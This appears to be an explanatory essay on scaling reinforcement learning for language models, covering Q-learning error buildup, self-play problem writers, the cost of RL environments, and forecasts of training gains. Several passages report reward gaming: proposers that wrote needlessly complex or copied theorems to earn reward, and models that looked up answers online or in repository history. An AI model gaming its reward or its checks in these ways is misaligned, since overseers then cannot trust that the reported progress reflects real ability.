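This is one of their reasons for doubting that a universal scaling law for RL exists. In pretraining, the text stays the same as the model improves, but in RL the model's behavior determines what data it sees next, and the rewards determine which behavior it tries. A curve therefore depends on how the environment interacts with the learning algorithm. The study tested only one algorithm, so another might avoid the crossover. The doubt seems justified, but it applies only to a single formula for every environment. Forecasts within one environment, like those the study produced, can still be useful.

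### Why unlimited data can fail

All of these agents learned from fresh attempts, as language models do with GRPO. Fresh attempts can be collected quickly in a simulated game, but in robotics, collecting as many as a language model uses in RL would take months. Q-learning avoids this delay because it can learn from any record of past behavior, whoever produced it. If Q-learning scaled well, developers could reuse very large collections of these records.

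Q-learning estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each recorded step, with reward *r* and next situation *s*′, it moves the estimate toward

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*a*′ ranges over the actions available in *s*′, and γ, which is equal to or slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The target includes another of the model's own estimates. If that estimate is wrong, the error passes to the estimate for the step before it, then to the one before that. Errors don't spread this way in next-token prediction, because the target is the token that actually came next.

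*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors in value estimates build up in an artificial task resembling a combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions at every step, and a mistake sends it back to the start. Each step subtracts one point, so the correct value of a position is minus the number of steps remaining. If every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-step lock is off by about 41 points. A wrong choice at the first step loses only one extra point, so even a small difference between the errors for the two actions can make the wrong one look better.

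The usual remedy is to add up the real rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. With 64 steps between estimates, the same lock needs 64 links instead of 4,096, and the error in the example shrinks to 0.64. In the experiments, the ordinary method and the 64-step version matched their immediate targets about equally well, but the ordinary method's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors were largest far from the goal, as expected. Using a larger network or a lower learning rate helped little.

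The researchers then tried four simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount, and removed other difficulties, such as interpreting camera images. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes. One method relied only on imitation, without Q-learning, so errors in Q-learning's estimates can't be the only cause. Models up to 35 times larger did better on some tasks but still leveled off, and occasionally got worse.

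Park and colleagues point out that choosing actions is difficult for a separate reason, which is that the right movement now may depend in a complicated way on a goal a thousand steps away. In their method, SHARSA, one part of the system proposes nearby subgoals, the method picks the one with the highest estimated value, and another part works out the movements needed to reach it. Together with value estimates that span several steps, this made SHARSA the only method to make real progress on all four tasks. It didn't master them all, and in some cases more data made it slightly worse.

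In a companion post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park notes that most such techniques shorten the chain only by a constant factor. If every link covers 64 steps, a task 64 times as long has as many links as the original task had at one step per link. *Transitive RL* (2025) estimates the value of a long route by combining the values of two shorter ones. If each route splits in half, a 1,000-step route needs only about ten levels of joining. The method often did better than earlier ones on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains on the short segments first, so that each estimate uses ones already updated. But joining segments this way measures only how well the recorded behavior did, so the method needs a second objective to find better routes.

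Splitting long tasks into short segments also has a drawback. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on these segments can make the best strategy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. For example, an action that looks wasteful over 50 steps may turn out to be useful after 500.

Most RL for language models scores whole attempts, which avoids the chain of estimates. This takes a lot of compute when one attempt lasts hours or days, so the lack of a scalable way to reuse old experience could matter more as tasks get longer.

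### Models that write their own problems

AlphaZero's self-play doesn't carry over directly to language models, because most useful tasks aren't contests. One early method, SPIN, trained a model against its own previous version. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its training data, which means the model ends up imitating that data. In more recent systems, a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and a program checks the answers.

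Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both parts. It writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out one of the three from the others. If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − *s*, or zero if *s* is 0 or 1

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. This encourages the proposer to write harder problems as the solver improves, much as the opponent in self-play becomes harder to beat as the player improves.

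Without any human-written problems, the system scored an average of 1.8 points higher across math and coding than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Although all the training was on code, the 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by 15.2 points on math. This is good evidence that models can learn transferable skills from self-generated problems, but it doesn't show that the gains continue with longer training.

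Other systems have stalled early. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) came close to their best performance within about 50 updates in the first round of training. A second round helped, but later rounds added little or nothing.

### How the problem writer goes wrong

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why self-play stalls by running it for much longer than earlier work did. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,323 math theorems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one as practice.

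When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length, and most became long lists of alternatives joined by "or". The solver had more usable practice problems than before but made less progress on the original theorems. This is another case of overoptimization, but here the proposer exploited its own reward, while Lean still checked the proofs correctly.

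The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. Multiplying the two scores kept the proposer's theorems close to normal. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the estimate can vary by about 1.1%. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorem mattered more. With neither, self-play did no better than ordinary RL, whose ceiling was 7% lower than the full system's.

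A frozen proposer helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer could write. Training the solver with CISPO, which did well in the long math runs of Khatri and colleagues, also failed. The solver's answers became so uniform that it solved each practice theorem either always or never, and the proposer stopped receiving any reward. An objective that scales well on a fixed set of problems may therefore be a poor choice for self-play.

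After about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each theorem per round, the small model had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The small model had also trained on those theorems, so the comparison favors it. The clearest gain is that self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never proved, though it used twice as many attempts in total.

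Difficulty is also a poor guide to what a problem teaches. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on a practice problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. Compared with the *Absolute Zero* reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on math. The reference set consisted of 32 math problems, which makes the gain in math less surprising.

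In the same experiments, a run that rewarded only the solver averaged 48.0% on math, compared with 47.7% when the proposer also received the difficulty reward. One run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of the benefit of *Absolute Zero* may come from practicing on checked problems rather than from teaching the proposer to make them hard.

The new reward made copying a shortcut. In a Lean version, each practice theorem was generated from one that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that earlier theorem also served as the reference. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible practice theorems were near copies of the theorems they came from. Adding a reward for novelty suppressed the copying.

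Some protection seems necessary. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tried seven combinations of rewards and filters on two kinds of programming task. Without the filter on generated problems, training collapsed and never recovered, whatever the reward. The more cautious method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer a few human-written examples and keeps only problems of medium difficulty. None of these systems has an equivalent of the rules of Hex, which make every new game both valid and relevant. Developers have to build both qualities into the process, and the proposer can exploit each new measure of them.

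### Buying and building environments

Besides using models to write tasks, frontier developers build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces for a model to act in, such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping site or a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction and a grader to the environment. Barber and Denain gathered information for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. They reported that math and code environments came first, and that demand was growing fastest for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

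A task typically cost $200 to $2,000, and training on it used roughly $2,400 worth of compute. A cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste more money on compute than its low price saves. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which at those prices would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. If RL compute grows tenfold and each task uses the same amount, spending on tasks grows tenfold too.

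Interviewees wanted new tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. They also wanted difficulty to increase smoothly, so that progress on some tasks lets the model start solving others. Their biggest operational problem was maintaining quality as task production grew. Models find solutions online or look up the fix in a repository's later history, and closing such loopholes takes many revisions.

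Developers vary the environments as well as the tasks so that skills carry over to new environments. A model that practices a thousand tasks in one spreadsheet program can learn habits that work only there. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents learn to adapt only if the environment's rules change during training. *SPADE* (2026) cites several studies in which more environments led to better generalization. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Most training keeps the harness fixed.

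Generated tasks may eventually lower the cost. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer acts in an environment and then writes a task based on what it did, so the goal is reachable. The states it passed through become checkpoints, and a solver that completes part of the task still earns some reward. This gives long tasks intermediate signals, much as subgoals did for the robots.

### Learning from experience

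Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest case for this direction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to make it superhuman in most important ones, because existing human data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. The data has to improve along with the learner, and they warn that any fixed method of generating it will soon fall behind. Data from interaction with the world can keep improving, because a more capable agent can attempt things that produce new kinds of evidence.

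Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through RL. Bailey and colleagues' test of an unchanging proposer supports the warning about fixed methods. Silver and Sutton call AlphaZero's scalability "potentially unlimited", but the environment limits how much a system can learn from experience. In small board games, AlphaZero stops improving once it plays perfectly.

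Silver and Sutton also want to replace human judgments of an answer with its consequences, such as exam results for a tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. An experiment can show that a new idea works even if a human judge would fail to recognize its value and reject it. But exam results are only a proxy for education, and a tutor can raise them by teaching to the test. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to adjust which signals count. That might work, but it requires human labels again, and it leaves open how often training would need them.

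The case against imitation looks weaker than it did in April 2025, when "Welcome to the Era of Experience" said that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster, although better algorithms and generated text may account for much of that. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. The evidence favors adding experience to imitation more than replacing imitation with experience.

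In their 2026 interview, Patel presented Amodei with a version of Sutton's objection to language models, while cautioning that it might not be Sutton's own view. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need one specially built environment to learn Excel and another to learn a web browser, since people pick these up on the job. If developers have to build each skill, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

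Amodei replied that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining was never meant to cover every possible sentence. As an example of generalization, he recalled giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He guessed that the gap in data between models and people probably doesn't matter, partly because a trained model can learn a great deal from a million tokens of context without changing its parameters.

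Patel then asked why companies build environments for particular programs if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the purpose is generalization. Spending on copies of office software is consistent with either view, since a developer would buy them to teach those programs or to add variety. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks transfer less well than others, which suggests that breadth requires more varied tasks, not just more of them.

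The two positions are partly compatible. Human learning may depend on something that current models lack, and RL may still keep improving those models, though with much more data than humans need. For scaling, the important disagreement is whether each new environment reduces the practice a model needs to learn the next skill. If it does, spending on environments could eventually stop growing in step with ability. A direct test would train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and measure how much practice each model needs in an unfamiliar one.

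## Predicting which training approaches will keep improving

Few developers can afford to try every idea in a full-sized training run. Instead, they test ideas in small runs, fit a curve to each idea's results, and spend the large budget on the idea whose curve looks most promising. The results of the large run can differ from the curve's prediction for many reasons.

### Early leaders and late leaders

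Suppose a developer is comparing two RL recipes, one fast and one slow. Both start from a model that passes 30% of the test problems, and both follow the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their RL runs, with a steepness of 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% and needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After *C* GPU-hours, the pass rates are:

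Fast: 0.30 + 0.20 / (1 + 1,000 / *C*)

Slow: 0.30 + 0.30 / (1 + 3,000 / *C*)

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 34.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| 30,000 | 49.4% | 57.3% |

A developer who stops both runs after 1,000 hours and keeps the leader will choose the fast recipe, which is 8 points behind by 30,000 hours. Choosing the recipe with the higher ceiling can also be a mistake, because at 2,000 hours the fast recipe still leads, 43.3% to 42.0%. The developer needs to compare the predicted scores at the budget that will be available. The ceiling is a good substitute only when that budget is far beyond the point where the curves cross.

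Researchers often express the value of a new method as a single number, the compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines it as the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new one needs. In this example, the gain depends on the performance level chosen. Reaching 37.5% takes 600 hours with the fast recipe and 1,000 with the slow one, so switching to the slow recipe has a gain of 0.6, which is a loss. The gain is 1 at 45% and 3.7 at 49%. Above 50% it is infinite, because the fast recipe never reaches those levels. If many real improvements behave like this, small trials will lead developers to reject methods that would have worked better at full scale.

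### Ceilings fitted before the bend

To prefer the slow recipe after 1,000 hours, the developer would have to know its ceiling, and the early data contain very little information about it. Well before the midpoint, the gain on a curve with a steepness of 1 is approximately

(*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) × *C* / *C*<sub>mid</sub>

The data therefore determine the ratio of the total gain to the midpoint, but not either quantity separately. For the slow recipe, that ratio is 0.30 / 3,000. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 7,000 hours has the same ratio, 0.70 / 7,000.

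| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 3,000 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| 30,000 | 57.3% | 86.8% |

On a test of 1,000 problems with one attempt at each, chance typically moves a score in this range by about 1.5 points. The developer therefore can't reliably tell these curves apart at 1,000 hours, though they end up almost 30 points apart. By 3,000 hours the difference is clear. In practice the developer doesn't know the steepness either, which makes early estimates of the ceiling even less reliable.

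Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well forecasters could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, using 682 real runs. A skill of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than assuming the curve stays at its last observed value. On pretraining and fine-tuning losses, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On RL, where most of the curves are noisy rewards, the best one in the main comparison scored 0.13.

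Language models that also read the run's settings, description and code did better on RL, reaching 0.43. In one set of experiments, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the observed 20%. The early curves couldn't reflect the change, so keeping whichever run was ahead was right in 46% of 36 pairs, about the same as guessing. Two language models that read a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs correctly. This was a single, fairly clean test, but it suggests that knowing what a change does to training can improve predictions more than a better curve fit. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

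### When the measure misleads

A fitted ceiling depends on the test as well as the recipe. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. Two recipes with different limits could then level off at the same score, and the developer would conclude that they are equally good. Developers usually respond by switching to a harder or cleaner test, but scores from the old and new tests don't lie on the same curve.

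Pretraining loss is less prone to this problem, but it isn't a fixed measure either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900 nats, its loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is divided into 900, though the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain the 2026 drop in loss unless the scheme changed again. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

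Kaplan describes other changes that can worsen the measured loss without making the finished model weaker after RL, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. A developer can change how the step size shrinks at the end of pretraining, add a second objective, or train by diffusion. Kaplan worries that companies would do this if a safety limit depended on the loss. Even without such a limit, these changes would mislead a developer who compares recipes by loss alone.

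### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

Developers also want to know what scores a finished model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this from several thousand models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the attainable score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

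The researchers fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months. If the curve still holds, 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that target. But a curve drawn far too high would also miss by only 2 points, because the share can't exceed 100%. The study's other measure does penalize such curves. By that measure, the S-curve's error on later models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute clearly helps predict the best scores, but only moderately.

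The forecasts failed on math. The study estimates that the top score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in its data. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than reasoning, the top score at that size rose from 15% to 52%. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The fitted curve gave 54% on MATH for that much compute. The comparison with 94% is rough because the two figures come from different fits, but the 40-point gap is too large for that to explain.

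Math is also a subject where developers had greatly changed the later stages of training. After pretraining alone, models were already close to the attainable scores on knowledge tests, but far below them on math and on following instructions. Forecasts based on pretraining compute were therefore most accurate where later training mattered least. The tests of these forecasts also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they show how well the relationship lasts over time, but not whether it extends to a model ten times larger.

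*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on release date. Release date has the advantage of reflecting better recipes as well as larger budgets. But a forecast based on it assumes that both will keep changing at their current pace, and it can't help a developer choose between two recipes available today.

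### Ord's case against scaling RL

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. The argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) begins with information. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning whether an attempt passed gives on average

*p* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *p*)) bits

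This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits from every token for most of a pretraining run. An attempt at a hard math problem may take 10,000 tokens, so RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For a software task that takes a million tokens, it provides 3 million times less.

Ord says these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He also notes that a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth more than others. For example, much of the text on the internet is of little use.

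The 3 bits also include surprise that no model could remove. Under the Chinchilla formula, the 70-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.8 bits per token, of which only an estimated 0.36 bits or so are reducible. Counting only the reducible part divides Ord's ratios by about eight, which still leaves them in the thousands or higher.

A more important objection is that RL may not need many bits. Choosing one of 1,000 strategies that a model has already learned takes only about 10 bits. If RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it learned in pretraining, as much of the evidence suggests, a little information can improve performance a lot. That would also fit Ord's own explanation for RL's success, that it deeply improves performance in the areas developers train on. He predicted that models would gain fewer unexpected abilities outside those areas than they had from pretraining.

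### How Ord gets to a million

Later that month, Ord estimated in three steps how much RL training would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

1. Each generation up to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, which is two tenfold increases.
2. Earlier estimates, including one from Jones's board games, suggest that letting a model compute about 1,000 times longer when it answers is worth as much as 100 times more training. That is three tenfold increases.
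3. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on the AIME contest from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in compute at answering time raised it from about 20% to 80%. RL therefore seems to need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, or six in all.

Six tenfold increases make a millionfold increase. This result depends heavily on the ratio used in the last step. Ord's readings of the charts, 33 points against 60, give a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2, which lowers the estimate to about 280,000. A ratio of 1.5 would lower it to about 32,000. The estimate also assumes that the middle of the curve on one math contest, where scores can't exceed 100%, is a guide to everything that changes between GPT generations.

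Ord's argument about total compute is stronger because it doesn't depend on the factor of a million. When RL uses only 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and that the next tenfold increase might be the last to add so little to the total.

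Some critics replied that laboratories would look for better methods instead of making a wasteful one a million times larger. That was reasonable to expect, but nobody could predict how much better the methods would be or when they would arrive. Others disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. They pointed out that GPT-4.5 had only about 10 to 15 times the compute of GPT-4, not 100 times, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. Ord answered that the loss might well have stayed on trend, but the practical benefit of lowering it had shrunk.

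### What the later models showed

Kaplan's article gives data relevant to both sides. The figures below, as 机器之心 reports them, combine OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

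GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so o3's better training after pretraining made up for its higher loss. The table also shows how much each kind of compute adds. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the index rose by 6.5 points. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, whose loss is close to GPT-4's. If each further tenfold increase adds the same number of points, a GPT generation (100 times more pretraining compute) is worth 20 points, and matching it takes about 1,000 times more RL compute, compared with Ord's estimate of a million.

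This estimate is no more trustworthy than Ord's. It rests on two pairs of models that also differed in other ways, and some of o3's gain may come from thinking for longer. But since the same method gives a million from one set of charts and a thousand from another, developers can't use it to decide how much to spend on RL.

Ord was largely right about pretraining up to the time he wrote. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which means that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Then the loss began to fall quickly. It dropped by about 0.12 between February and November 2026 on the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted for 2026, compared with the drop of less than 0.02 expected from their trend for 2022 to early 2026. Ord's worry that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more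 intelligence therefore looks much weaker now, although the recovery came from pretraining and not from the kind of scaling he criticized.

Ord's prediction of narrower gains is harder to judge, because pretraining and RL improved together. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Developers train models heavily on mathematics, so this result fits Ord's account and rival accounts equally well.

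Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the 2026 rate, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, but at the earlier rate it would take almost a year and a half. Even if we knew the correct date, we would not know what a model with that loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

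### Scaling the objective or changing the recipe

Models can improve because developers use more compute or because they use a better training recipe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the second kind of improvement software progress and defines it as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Software progress can happen without any change to the training objective. Next-token prediction has the same formula now as it had for GPT-1, but the networks, data and training settings have all changed.

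Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability over the past few years, so much that training compute is now a weaker indicator of a model's strength than pretraining loss. Results from Anthropic's models partly support this view. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

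Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating data and RL. Some of the progress counted as algorithmic therefore depends on compute that isn't included in the finished model's training budget. A better training recipe also helps only if the objective can still improve the model.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much of the gains comes from better recipes and how much from more compute. A laboratory could find out for pretraining by running its 2023 and 2026 recipes at several compute budgets and measuring the loss on the same text. The gap between the two loss curves would give the contribution of the newer recipe, and their slopes would give the contribution of compute. If the gap grew with the budget, as it does for the fast and slow recipes, the split would depend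 on the budget.

The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

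*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. The 80% applies only to the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 38% of all current progress. The estimate doesn't cover how much of the original pace came from larger training runs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

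An acceleration like this is hard to predict from past trends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the previous trend on the Epoch index in 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that, at the rate METR estimated, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in the year after October 2025. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have expected only about half of that.

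A forecast for a single benchmark can miss by much more. Suppose a forecaster predicts that models will score 30% on a new test, and they reach 90%. That 60-point error is less extreme than it looks, because scores change quickly in the middle of an S-curve. If the curve starts at zero and has a steepness of 1 and a ceiling of 100%, going from 30% to 90% takes 21 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better recipes as well as larger budgets. With the steepness of 1.7 from the longest of Khatri and colleagues' runs, it takes 6 times as much. A forecaster who expected budgets to grow on schedule but recipes to improve slowly could easily underestimate effective compute by that much.
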